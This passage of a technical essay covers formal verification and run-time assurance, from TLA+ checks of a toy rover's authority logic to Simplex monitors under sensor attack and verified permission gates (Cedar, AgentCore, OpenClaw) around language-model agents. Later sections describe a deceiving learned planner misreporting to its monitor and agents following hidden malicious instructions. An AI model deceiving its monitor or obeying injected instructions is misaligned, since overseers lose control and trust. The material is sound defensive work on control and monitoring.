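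The available comparisons are mostly between model checkers, and no tool is consistently best. Fritzsch and colleagues cite a study of aircraft landing gear in which only NuSMV completed every task, and a study of flight guidance systems in which neither NuSMV nor Spin had a clear advantage. They built prototypes in both before choosing. An engineer starting a new project could do the same with a reduced version of the rules, as long as the test also includes one model close to full size, because a tool can look adequate on simplified rules, as TLC did on the drone rules.

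### What the standards accept

Safety standards differ in how strongly they call for formal verification. ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic malfunctions in road vehicles, focuses on failure analysis and testing. Fu and colleagues note that it doesn't strictly require formal verification. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends formal methods more strongly as the required level of safety rises.

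In aviation, DO-333, a supplement to the software standard DO-178C, allows formal analysis to replace some reviews and tests, though tests on the real computer are still necessary. The developer has to justify that the method is sound, and has to describe and justify every assumption behind the analysis. For example, a developer who assumed that "state variables are always monitored correctly" would need to provide evidence for it.

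Schmid and colleagues describe what BMW had to do to comply with ISO 26262. The standard determined which failures they had to cover. It treats combinations of three or more failures as safe unless the system's own safety concept specifies otherwise. This limit, like the single-failure limit for Finnish reactors, suits independent breakdowns better than attacks.

The engineers also had to show that the model, the formulas and the tool were reliable, because a violation that NuSMV missed could end up in a car. They put faults into the model and confirmed that NuSMV reported them. To test the formulas, they reversed the required outcome, which should produce a violation, and then reversed the triggering condition as well, which should make the violation disappear. Independent reviewers confirmed that the work complied with the standard.

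ISO 26262 covers parts that malfunction, but a sensor can give misleading readings without being broken. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, for example when a perception system works as designed but fails to recognise something in fog. In Fu and colleagues' design, a monitor checks whether the road, weather and light are within the range the system was designed for. The car pulls over when they aren't, even if no part has failed. ISO 21448 doesn't cover deliberate falsification, which falls under the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434.

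Which standard applies to a false reading depends on whether the sensor broke, fog interfered with it, or someone falsified the reading. The rover's TLA+ module didn't need this distinction.

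## Checking that the code matches the specification

TLC reads the rover's TLA+ module, but never the program that runs on the rover. Suppose the module has the correct guard, r' >= 2, and a programmer writes this in C:

```
if (reading >= 1) move(); else hold();
```

TLC still reports four states and no violation, but the real rover moves on a reading of 1 and hits the obstacle. The argument W, S ⊢ R applies only to a machine that satisfies S, which this rover does not. In *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, which covers a large Microsoft system, Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) likewise point out that high-level specifications alone guarantee nothing about production code.

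### From review to proof

Davis (2025), in *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, describes the problem with two sets. One contains every behaviour the specification permits, and the other contains every behaviour the code can produce. If the second set lies entirely inside the first, the code refines the specification, and the specification's safety properties hold for the code too. Engineers have four main ways to look for a mismatch, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

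| Link | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Review | A person's reading of the specification and of the code | Whatever the reader overlooks |
| Tests generated from the model | Behaviours taken from the specification with the code's response | Inputs and events that the specification leaves out |
| Trace checking | Recorded runs of the code with the steps the specification permits | Runs that nobody recorded |
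| Refinement proof | Every possible run of the code with the specification | Errors in the specification, the proof tools or the unproved code |

For the rover, a test generator could produce four tests from the module that allows any reading. They would give the code a reading of 0, 1, 2 or 3 and expect hold, hold, move and move, respectively. The faulty program fails the second test. A rule with memory, such as the one that stops the rover for good after a failed check, needs tests with several readings in a row, and there are already 4³ = 64 sequences of three readings. None of these tests covers a reading of −1 or a sensor that sends nothing, because the module contains neither.

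A refinement proof has to show that, for every possible reading, the program moves only if the reading is 2 or more. In *IronFleet*, Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues gave a refinement proof for a complex distributed system. They combined TLA-style refinement with Hoare logic, which uses what is true before a piece of code runs to prove what will be true afterwards.

### A log that matches no permitted step

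Suppose the faulty rover writes its reading and action to a log in every cycle, and an engineer wants to know whether the module permits what it did. Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, turn this question into a job for TLC. For the rover, their method amounts to adding a line counter l, which starts at 1, and allowing only those steps that agree with the current line of the log:

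```
TraceNext == /\ l <= Len(Log)
             /\ Next
             /\ r' = Log[l].r
             /\ a' = Log[l].a
             /\ l' = l + 1
```

Starting from the state (3, 3, HOLD), TLC finds this:

| Log line | Reading | Action | Matching state (d, r, a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | MOVE | (2, 3, MOVE) |
| 2 | 2 | MOVE | (1, 2, MOVE) |
| 3 | 1 | MOVE | none, because a reading of 1 requires HOLD |

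The longest match covers only two of the three lines, so the check fails. TLC can't print a counterexample, because no single behaviour explains why none matched all three lines, but the engineer can start looking for the problem where the longest match ends.

The result depends on what the code logs. If it logs only the readings 3, 2, 1, TLC fills in the missing actions, chooses HOLD for the third, and accepts the log even though the rover has just hit the obstacle. Cirstea and colleagues warn that TLC can wrongly accept incomplete logs in this way. If the rover runs for one more cycle, it logs a reading of 0, and TLC rejects the log because the honest module doesn't permit that reading after a hold at distance 1.

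A complete log of r and a doesn't contain the actual distance d. If an adversary adds 1 to every reading, a correctly programmed rover that starts at distance 2 logs 3 MOVE, 2 MOVE, 1 HOLD. The honest module permits that sequence, so the check passes even though the rover collided. Trace checking tests whether the code follows the authority logic, and it relies on the specification's assumptions about the environment. It makes sense to check logs against the module that allows any reading, because a mismatch there comes from the code, not the sensor.

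### What trace checking has found

Cirstea and colleagues found mismatches between the code and the specification in every system they tried. Some were programming errors. For example, in one protocol, a manager commits a transaction once every participant has reported that it is ready. A program that counts these reports, instead of recording who sent them, may count a repeated message twice and commit too early. Other mismatches came from a specification that was too strict, or from code that did in one step what the specification did in two.

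Detailed logs also make the check faster. For a run of that protocol with 16 participants, TLC explored 91 states when the log contained all the variables and events. With only event names, it explored 557,000 states using depth-first search, which follows one possible match as far as it goes before trying another. TLC's usual breadth-first search didn't finish within an hour.

The largest of these case studies is Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), which keeps identical copies of a ledger on several servers. CCF has 63,000 lines of C++, and its protocol for agreeing on the ledger's contents grew out of a published one called Raft. Howard and colleagues report six serious faults in this protocol, five of which threatened safety and one liveness. They fixed all six before any user was affected. No single method found them all:

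- Exhaustive model checking, which took 48 hours on a 128-core machine, revealed that the servers could elect two leaders at once. The fault had caused no harm because operators happened to add and remove servers one at a time.
- Comparing the code with the specification by eye revealed a missing check that the original Raft paper requires. The first fix passed every test and went into the product, but a later simulation showed that it was unsafe too.
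- Trace checking revealed that a counter could decrease in the code but not in the specification. After the engineers changed one line of the specification to match the code, simulation found a sequence of 34 states that broke a main safety property. A test then confirmed the fault in the real program.
- Existing tests had already triggered another safety fault, but their pass conditions were too weak to notice it. The logs from those tests failed the trace check.

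The decreasing counter is the clearest example of why the code needs to be checked against the specification. Until the engineers corrected the specification, TLC had been checking a design that the code did not implement. Howard and colleagues also say they had been fixing safety violations that existed only in the specification, while the code contained faults that no check of the specification could find.

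The work was manageable for a team with expert help from Kuppe, who leads TLC's development. Adding the logging took about a day. Writing a version of the trace specification that accepted most of the logs took about two engineer-months, including improvements to TLC. A second, simpler specification took one engineer-week. The trace checks now run automatically whenever someone changes the code.

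### Why it failed at MongoDB

In 2020 Davis and a colleague spent ten weeks trying to check traces from the MongoDB database server against its specification, using about 300 existing tests and a randomised one. The traces never matched. MongoDB runs many threads at once and avoids global locks, so it took a month to record a consistent snapshot of its variables. The specification also had an old leader step down at the same instant a new one took over, while in the code these were separate steps. The engineers knew about this simplification and tried to correct for it when they processed the logs, but ran out of time.

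Cirstea and colleagues think MongoDB's engineers should have let TLC infer the missing values and combine steps. Davis replies that he and his colleagues knew in 2020 that logging only some of the values was an option, but worried the check would then miss bugs. The rover's log of readings shows this worry was reasonable. CCF also had an advantage unrelated to TLC, because its test driver ran all the servers in a fixed order on a single clock. Authority logic that runs in one loop and writes one line per cycle is closer to this easy case. BMW's arbitration logic, with seven state machines spread over two channels, may be closer to MongoDB.

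Max Hirschhorn, the third engineer on Davis's project, had more success with generated tests. MongoDB's mobile database lets several people edit a list offline and then merges their changes, using 21 rules in about 1,000 lines of C++. Hirschhorn translated the rules into TLA+ in two weeks, and TLC crashed on one combination of edits because of an infinite recursion that was also in the C++ code. He then limited the model to three users who each make one change to a three-item list, and generated a test from each of its 4,913 behaviours. Together the tests exercised every branch of the merging code, compared with 21% for handwritten tests and 92% for millions of runs with random inputs. The tests gave MongoDB good evidence that its C++ code and a new version in another language merged changes in the same way, though they don't rule out faults that appear only with a fourth user or a second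 change.

The 2015 article *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* reports that Amazon's engineers have used formal specification and model checking since 2011. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, a more recent account by Brooker and Desai, describes TLA+ as central to that approach and also covers "semi-formal" methods. For example, engineers on Amazon's S3 storage service wrote simplified models of program components in Rust, an ordinary programming language, and used them to track the program's expected state. Howard and colleagues note that this approach explores only the states that the tests can reach.

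Amazon's DynamoDB database had a major outage in October 2025. Anyone citing the outage for or against these methods first has to establish whether the part that failed had a specification and, if so, whether anyone had checked the code against it.

### Specifications written by language models

Much of this work would take less effort if a language model could write an accurate specification from existing code, but the 30 models in the March 2026 evaluation scored poorly. Even a specification that describes an algorithm correctly may not match a particular program, as MongoDB's engineers found with a human-written one.

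MongoDB is nevertheless optimistic about having language models write specifications once an automated conformance check exists. That order seems right, because the check can reject a bad draft without a person reading it. However, a trace check alone can pass a draft that permits too much. If a model wrote that the rover may either move or hold on any reading, every log of readings from 0 to 3 would pass, including the one from the faulty program. Generated tests would expose this draft, because it permits the rover to hold on a reading of 3 and the real rover never does. The draft would also violate the invariant MoveRule (the rover moves only on a reading of at least 2). A machine-written specification therefore needs both trace checks and generated tests, as well as properties that come from somewhere other than the code. If a language model derives the properties from the faulty program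 too, it may write that the rover moves only on a reading of at least 1, and all the checks will pass despite the fault.

### Bugs around verified code

A refinement proof should remove these doubts for the code it covers. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, tested how well this works in practice. They spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16:

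| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the proved code to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | A crash at the wrong moment erased saved data |
| Specification | 2 | A client check tested a condition that was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |

None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols that the proofs covered. The researchers also sampled 555 bug reports from one year of four widely used systems without such proofs, and 12 were protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. But they searched the verified systems deliberately and found no protocol bugs, which is good evidence that the proofs worked for the parts they covered.

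Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang. One let a client hide extra commands inside the text of a single request, because the code that packed the request didn't mark where each argument ended. The proved protocol would have replicated the injected commands faithfully. Another caused a crash in code generated from a proved function. Its logic was correct, but the proof didn't cover how much memory the function would use when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

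A controller's shim layer includes its sensor and motor drivers. Suppose the rover's authority logic has been proved correct, but its sensor driver repeats the last reading whenever the sensor returns nothing. The rover reads a distance of 3 and moves to 2, then reads 2 and moves to 1. If the sensor misses the next cycle, the driver supplies another 2, and the rover moves again and hits the obstacle. An adversary could cause this collision just by blocking the sensor, without falsifying any readings.

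The specification and tool bugs are more worrying in one respect, because they can make a proof succeed when it shouldn't. IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request only once. The researchers changed seven lines to disable the code that removes duplicates, and the proof still passed. IronFleet's developers disagreed that this was a bug, since they didn't think they had promised that property. The faulty build tool was also IronFleet's. If the prover crashed, the tool accepted any program, even one that asserted FALSE.

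Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing the parts that a proof relies on. They deliberately broke the code to see whether verification would fail, gave the verification tools programs they should reject, and ran the shim layer with duplicated packets and interrupted disk writes. Their toolkit can automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found.

### Verified aircraft and a red team

The US defence research agency DARPA set up the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) to protect vehicles from cyberattack. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) is the final report on SMACCM, one of the programme's projects. It notes that designers of embedded software could once assume failures were random and independent, rather than coordinated and malicious. The project rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and much of the software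 of the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

The strongest proof that Cofer, Gacek and colleagues describe in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* covers seL4, the small operating-system kernel on the computers that communicate with the ground. It shows that the kernel's executable code matches its specification and keeps programs isolated from one another, except where the design lets them communicate.

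A different tool checked the design of the whole system, including some of its authority logic. Ground stations have different levels of control over the helicopter, which must not act on a message from a station whose level is too low. The tool proved properties like this one from each component's contract, which states what the component assumes and what it guarantees. The engineers then needed separate evidence, such as model checking or tests, that the lowest-level components met their contracts.

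Other parts had weaker assurance. The team wrote the new flight software in Ivory, a language that rules out common memory errors but doesn't guarantee that the software flies the aircraft correctly. Most of the tool that assembled the final system had no proof, and neither did the commercial operating system on the helicopter's flight computer. The engineers accepted the unproven operating system because the seL4 computer stood between it and the outside world.

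A red team of professional penetration testers had all the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and binaries. At the start of the project, it compromised the original quadcopter easily, in several ways, and the original helicopter within an hour. It found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. In flight demonstrations, the quadcopter withstood attacks over its radio link, and the helicopter withstood a malicious USB device and compromised camera software that tried to change its route.

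This is stronger evidence than an ordinary penetration test, because the testers didn't have to guess how anything worked. It comes from the developers' own account, though they quote the red team's conclusion, in its final report, that the aircraft is resilient against "most forms of attack". The evidence covers only the rebuilt parts and the kinds of attack the team considered. Cofer and colleagues assume that an authorised user may give any command, even one that destroys the aircraft, and they see no straightforward defence if an attacker takes over that user's identity. They also accept that anyone can jam the radio.

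The stated requirements and attacks concern commands, messages and software, and don't include falsified sensor input. The quadcopter estimates its position and motion with filters written in Ivory. A false satellite signal could cause such a filter to compute the wrong position without any memory error, and seL4 would deliver that position intact to the flight software.

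## Limiting authority at run time when deception cannot be ruled out

A controller can stay safe without detecting a deception if the error in its readings is bounded. Suppose an adversary can make the rover's reading r wrong by at most one unit. If the rover moves only when r is at least 3, instead of 2, the true distance before any move is at least 2. The move therefore leaves the rover at distance 1 or more.

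In the TLA+ module, this changes the line for the reading and the guard:

```
Next == /\ r' \in {x \in 0..3 : x >= d - 1 /\ x <= d + 1}
        /\ a' = IF r' >= 3 THEN "MOVE" ELSE "HOLD"
        /\ d' = IF a' = "MOVE" THEN d - 1 ELSE d
```

TLC finds nine states, and Clearance holds in all of them, although the rover never checks whether a reading is false. With this guard, an honest rover again stops one unit earlier. The adversary can still bring the rover to distance 1 by adding one unit to the reading at distance 2, or keep it at distance 3 forever by subtracting one from every reading.

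If readings can be wrong by up to e units, the guard must be r ≥ 2 + e, and an honest rover stops at distance 1 + e. With e = 2, the rover would need a reading of 4, which its sensor never gives, so it would never move.

### Where the bound comes from

The sensor's data sheet can't supply this bound. An accuracy of 10 cm describes a working sensor that nobody is interfering with. The engineer needs a reason why an adversary can't exceed the bound, and there are several places to look:

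- **The physics of the attack.** Tests might show that a false echo can shift the reading by only a limited amount before the sensor loses its signal.
- **A second sensor.** Suppose the rover has two range sensors, each accurate to 10 cm, and an adversary can falsify only one. The honest sensor reads at most 10 cm too far, so the smaller of the two readings is also at most 10 cm too far. A margin of 10 cm is enough, whatever the other sensor reads.
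- **An earlier position that someone has confirmed.** If an odometer is accurate to 5% and the adversary can't falsify it, the rover's position is uncertain by at most 0.5 m after 10 m of travel. The margin has to grow with distance until the next confirmed position.

If the bound is wrong, the guarantee fails. An adversary who can add two units to the reading makes the rover measure a distance of 3 when the true distance is 1, and the rover moves into the obstacle. The bound and the evidence for it therefore belong in W.

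### A simple controller behind a complex one

Adding a margin to the rover's authority logic is easy because the logic is a single condition, but a learned controller has no such condition to edit. Run-time assurance instead places a simpler mechanism between the complex controller and the actuators, without changing the controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a mechanism that filters the output of an unverified primary controller to keep the system safe. The primary controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

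The best-known form of run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture, from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues (2013), in *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems*, trace the name "run-time assurance" to a similar design by Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin. A Simplex system has four parts, and a safety argument needs something different from each:

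1. The complex controller needs no safety proof, though Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in it.
2. The fallback controller must keep the system safe from every state in which it might take over.
3. The monitor must call for the fallback while recovery is still possible. If the rover needs 0.25 metres to stop from 1 metre per second, and the monitor checks ten times a second, the rover can travel another 0.1 metres before the next check, so the monitor has to act at 0.35 metres.
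4. The switch must work in time on the real computer, even in the worst case.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) reports decision times for a Simplex design for mobile robots. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case, which was under 10% of the control period. The safety argument depends on the worst case, which is almost 150 times the average. The system stayed safe when faults were injected, and it also kept a controller trained by imitation learning within safe limits.

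Recent work on learned controllers often adopts Simplex. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses it because complete verification of realistic learned systems is not yet feasible. However, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to work out the switching rule for each system.

Simplex also helps against a deceiving controller. If a learned planner reports a clear path while its internal state represents an obstacle ahead, a monitor that measures the distance itself can still stop the rover. The monitor can't provide this protection if it relies on the planner's report. Al-Eryani (2026) makes the general point in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* that a monitor that reads only messages from the agents it supervises has no source of information outside their control, so it can't tolerate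 even one false source.

### Switching or adjusting the command

A Simplex monitor replaces the whole command. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with active set invariance filtering, which searches for the safe command closest to the one the primary controller issued.

Suppose a vehicle can accelerate or brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. At distance D from an obstacle and speed v, it can still stop if h = 2D − v² is at least 0. One version of the filter lets h shrink no faster than at a rate equal to h itself. The largest acceleration it allows is then h/(2v) − 1. At 1 metre per second, this gives:

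| Distance to obstacle | h | Largest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 2 | 0 (coast) |
| 1.0 m | 1 | −0.5 (half braking) |
| 0.5 m | 0 | −1 (full braking) |

A Simplex switch would let the primary controller keep accelerating until the vehicle was close to its stopping distance, and then brake fully. The filter acts earlier and more gently, but it takes more computation. Switching can also make the controls chatter as authority passes back and forth near the boundary. For the rover, the two methods are the same because its only alternative to moving is holding.

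Both methods calculate the command from an estimate of the distance. If the vehicle is 0.5 metres from the obstacle and an adversary makes the sensor read 1.5, the filter allows it to coast, and it crashes. A switch based on the same reading would leave the primary controller in charge.

### Monitors derived from a proof

A safety proof applies to the running system only while that system behaves like the model in the proof. ModelPlex, a method available in the prover KeYmaera X, derives a monitor that checks this. It turns the model into a formula about two successive measurements and proves that the formula holds only if the model could have gone from the first to the second. The safety proof applies while the formula holds, and a fallback takes over when the formula fails. For the rover, the formula would be the earlier check of each reading against the last reading and action.

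The original method assumed exact measurements. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends it to sensors whose error is at most a known amount, Δ. Before the system runs, someone has to prove that the controller's choices are safe for every true value within Δ of the reading. The rover's new guard meets this requirement with Δ = 1, because a reading of 3 means a distance of at least 2. While the system runs, the monitor checks that at least one pair of true values, each within Δ of its reading, fits the model.

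A slow drift can pass this check at every step. In one of their examples, an aircraft measures the speed of another that flies at a constant speed, with Δ = 0.1. Successive readings can honestly differ by up to 0.2, so a monitor that compares only neighbouring readings accepts all four in this table:

| Reading | True speeds that fit this reading | True speeds that fit all readings so far |
|---|---|---|
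| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| 0.68 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 0.58 to 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.85 | none |

Mitsch and Platzer's improved monitor carries forward the range in the last column, so it raises an alarm at the fourth reading. But if an adversary adds 0.3 to every reading from the start, the readings still fit one constant speed and neither monitor reacts. The theorems exclude this case by assuming that no sensor is ever wrong by more than Δ. Mitsch and Platzer rely on sensor fusion, which combines several sensors, to keep the error within Δ.

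In simulations with perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. In a simulated water tank with random sensor errors, 94% of the steps that passed the monitor actually fitted the model. Because the errors were random, this figure doesn't indicate how the monitor would perform against an adversary.

### When the monitor reads the same false value

A monitor beside a complex controller doesn't protect against false readings if both use the same sensor. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving car with a learned driving system and a separate safety layer. The safety layer finds obstacles in LiDAR data with a geometric method that is certain to detect any obstacle tall enough for its distance. This gives the car a maximum speed at which it can always stop in time. The guarantee assumes that all sensors work correctly and nothing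 corrupts their signals. The learned system uses the same kind of LiDAR data, along with camera images.

An earlier version of the safety layer stopped the car for every obstacle in view. The new version uses the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries to brake for obstacles in the car's own lane, release the throttle for those in adjacent lanes, and ignore the rest. Safety standards normally prohibit a safety layer from using unverified outputs. Bansal and colleagues prove that if lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other's outputs, using the lane estimate preserves the original guarantee, which covers failures of the learned obstacle detector alone.

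That kind of independence is too weak against an adversary. The two functions can process the same sensor data, so one false signal might make the car miss an obstacle and also misjudge which lane it is in. Bansal and colleagues calculate that when both functions fail and each fault has a 50% chance of spreading to the next component, the probability of a system failure is 50% with the old safety layer, 62.5% with the new one and 75% with none. They correctly consider this case outside the guarantee of either design, but an adversary could try to cause it.

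Separate hardware, independent sensing and a different fallback protect the rover against different problems:

| Safeguard | If someone takes over the planner's software | If someone falsifies the range sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor on its own computer, same range sensor | The monitor still works | The monitor gets the false reading |
| Monitor with an independent range sensor | The monitor works if the planner can't alter it | The monitor still gets a true reading |
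| Fallback that needs no range sensor | The fallback works once something triggers it | The fallback works once something triggers it |

Holding still is a good fallback for the rover because it needs no measurement of distance, though it wouldn't be enough if the obstacle could roll closer. An aircraft can't stop, and Auto GCAS needs a correct measurement of which way is up to recover safely. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a failed navigation system must not make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The Auto GCAS requirements therefore prevent automatic recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed. The aircraft then has no automatic protection, so an adversary who could imitate such a failure might be able to switch it off.

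### Acting on the worst state that fits

A monitor may be able to act safely even when it can't determine the true state. If two noiseless range sensors read 1 and 2, and either may be false, a monitor that uses the reading of 2 risks a collision. A monitor that stops whenever the sensors disagree is safe, but it also stops when they read 2 and 3, even though moving would be safe at either distance. The best rule is to use the smallest distance consistent with the readings, so the monitor stops when they are 1 and 2 and moves when they are 2 and 3.

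Al-Eryani compares these rules in a simulated mobile phone network, where a learned controller balances the load on six cells. The monitor takes measurements from eight sources: six phones, which an adversary might control, and two counters inside the base stations. It can determine the full state even if one source is false, but the adversary controls two. A cell counts as overloaded if its load deviates from the target by more than 1.

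| Monitor | Largest deviation | Fallback takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts one state that fits, chosen by the adversary | 52.9 | never |
| Fits one estimate to all readings (least squares) | 0.77 | step 14 |
| Hands over as soon as more than one state fits | 0.23 | step 5 |
| Uses the worst state that fits | 0.58 | step 13 |
| Uses the worst state that fits, but ignores the age of its readings | 18.5 | step 18 |

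The worst-state rule kept the network safe and let the learned controller run for eight steps longer than the most cautious rule did. The least-squares monitor also kept the network safe, but it has no guarantee against other attacks. The last monitor failed because it needs several readings to work out a state, and by then the state has changed. All five results come from one simulated attack without noise. With noise, the worst-state rule is safe only as long as the monitor doesn't wrongly exclude the true state.

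The monitor also needs less information than a full state estimate does, because it only has to determine which side of the safety limit the system is on. In Al-Eryani's network, it could tolerate one false source if every cell mattered, two if the limit applied to a single cell, and three if it applied to the total load. Trusted measurements made a bigger difference. With three counters inside the base stations, the monitor could tolerate false data from every phone source at once. Two counters in adjacent cells did better than two placed far apart, though Al-Eryani warns that another network might give the opposite result.

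### Forcing the fallback

None of these monitors prevents an adversary from triggering the fallback. If the rover has two range sensors, an adversary can keep it stopped for as long as they like by making one sensor read 0. In the phone network, an adversary who can push the load to the monitor's limit can force a handover at any time. This may not require false data, since phones can create real load and report it truthfully.

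The damage this does depends on when the complex controller gets its authority back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the state looks safe, from latched systems, which return it only once a separate release condition is met. Suppose the rover takes ten readings a second and the release condition is ten seconds without an alarm. One alarming reading in every hundred would then keep the rover in fallback permanently. Without the latch, each of those readings would stop it for only a tenth of a second. But an adversary whose false readings had raised an alarm would also regain influence after one normal reading.

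Oktenli's rover testbed uses hysteresis, which means setting separate thresholds for withdrawing and restoring authority. This has similar limits. It doesn't help if an adversary can move the trust score past both thresholds, and the gradual-decline experiment showed that a rule that reacts only to sharp drops can leave authority too high.

Requiring a longer period of normal readings is a weak remedy because an adversary can wait. A better release condition uses evidence the adversary couldn't have falsified, such as an operator measuring the rover's distance. Hobbs and colleagues list a person's decision as a possible release condition, along with a fixed delay and reaching a particular configuration.

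People can also disable a system that falls back repeatedly. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and pilots can turn it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do so. An adversary who could cause false activations might therefore remove the protection without defeating the monitor. To avoid nuisance activations, the designers had test pilots fly towards the ground and recover when they felt they had to. From these flights, the designers decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before recovery becomes impossible.

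The fallback should therefore be acceptable to the operator for a long time. Instead of stopping, the rover could creep forward slowly enough that a bumper switch stops it before it does any damage. This replaces Clearance with a weaker requirement, that the rover never hits anything hard enough to damage it, but the rover can keep working without the range sensor for as long as the adversary falsifies the readings.

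## Verified permission checks around AI agents

A language-model agent acts through tools, which are programs that send an email, change a database or issue a refund when the model calls them. In a common design, the agent only proposes a tool call, and a gate outside the model permits or refuses it according to fixed rules. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that this design is used because a model can invent facts or follow malicious instructions hidden in the text it reads, and advises developers to treat the model as an untrusted actor.

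### What the gate guarantees

Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop, and the gate permits refunds below $500. In TLA+, req is the refund the agent proposes and paid is the amount the shop pays in that step:

```
Init == req = 0 /\ paid = 0

Next == /\ req' \in 1..1000
        /\ paid' = IF req' < 500 THEN req' ELSE 0
```

The agent may propose any whole number of dollars up to 1,000, just as the adversary could give the rover any reading. TLC finds 1,001 states: the start, 499 in which the shop pays, and 501 in which the gate refuses. The invariant paid < 500 holds in all of them, so the guarantee doesn't require a probe to determine whether the agent is honest, mistaken or lying.

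The proof shows that no action outside the policy passes the gate. If every action goes through the gate, then no action outside the policy happens. The line for paid' builds in that assumption by letting the shop pay only what the gate permits. The proof doesn't show that the customer was owed a refund.

### What Amazon proved about Cedar

The rules in AWS's gate are written in Cedar, an open-source policy language. Each rule, called a policy, permits or forbids certain requests. Cedar's engine allows a request if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe how they modeled the engine in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs, and proved seven properties of the model. Four concern decisions: a forbid rule always wins, the default is to deny, every allowed request satisfies a permit rule,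 and the order of the rules makes no difference. The other three are that the engine can safely skip rules irrelevant to a request, that policies accepted by Cedar's validator never cause type errors, and that every function finishes.

The engine that AWS runs is a separate program in Rust, about nine times as long as the Lean model. To compare the two, the team generates millions of random policies and requests and looks for any on which they disagree. This is differential testing, and it does the same job as trace checking. The team also tests some properties of the Rust code directly. Work on the proofs had revealed four bugs in the validator, and by 2024 the tests had found 21 more:

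| What the test checks | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| The Rust engine makes the same decisions as the Lean model | 6 |
| The Rust validator accepts the same policies as the Lean model | 4 |
| Printing or formatting a policy and reading it back leaves it unchanged | 8 |
| Policies accepted by the validator cause no type errors | 3 |

In the last three bugs, the Rust code violated a property that the team had proved for the Lean model. The eight bugs in the third row came from code that has no Lean model. A bug there could matter as much as one in the engine, because the engine might correctly enforce a different policy from the one someone wrote.

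If a Cedar policy causes an error during evaluation, for example by referring to a missing field, the engine ignores that policy. When the faulty policy is a forbid rule, a request it should have blocked can get through. Cedar's validator rules out such errors, provided that requests have the fields and types the developer declared.

Policy in AgentCore, the AWS product that applies Cedar to agents, became generally available in March 2026, according to AWSInsider's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy Reaches General Availability* (2026). It blocks every tool call through its gateway unless a policy permits the call. It can also translate policies into formulas and compare them with a solver. In one AWS example, a policy refuses bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and an administrator adds a condition so that it refuses them only for orders above 200 units. The solver shows that the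 new policy is more permissive, since it now allows the discount on an order of 73 units, even though the extra condition looks stricter.

A language model can draft these policies from plain English, and the solver then flags drafts that permit everything or nothing. The solver can't detect that a limit of $5,000 should have been $500, because both are sensible rules.

### OpenClaw's models and their broken copies

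OpenClaw's TLA+ models cover several permission rules for its agent. The riskiest capability they cover is running commands on a node, a machine connected to the agent. The command must be on an allowlist, and someone must approve it if the operator has turned approvals on. Each approval is a token, so that nobody can reuse an old one. The command rules and the approval tokens each have a negative model, a deliberately broken copy.

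Another pair of models covers a limit on how many pairing requests can wait at once. Suppose the limit is three, two requests are waiting, and two more arrive together. If the program checks the limit and adds the request in separate steps, both new requests can pass the check before either is added, which leaves four waiting. The broken model has this flaw, while the correct one checks the limit and adds the request in a single step.

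OpenClaw describes the models as a security regression suite rather than a proof that the agent is secure. TLC checks a bounded number of states, the TypeScript code can drift from the models, and some claims assume correct deployment and configuration. For example, an operator who never turns approvals on satisfies the approval rule without approving anything. The broken copies don't test whether the code has the same flaws.

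### Permitted but not intended

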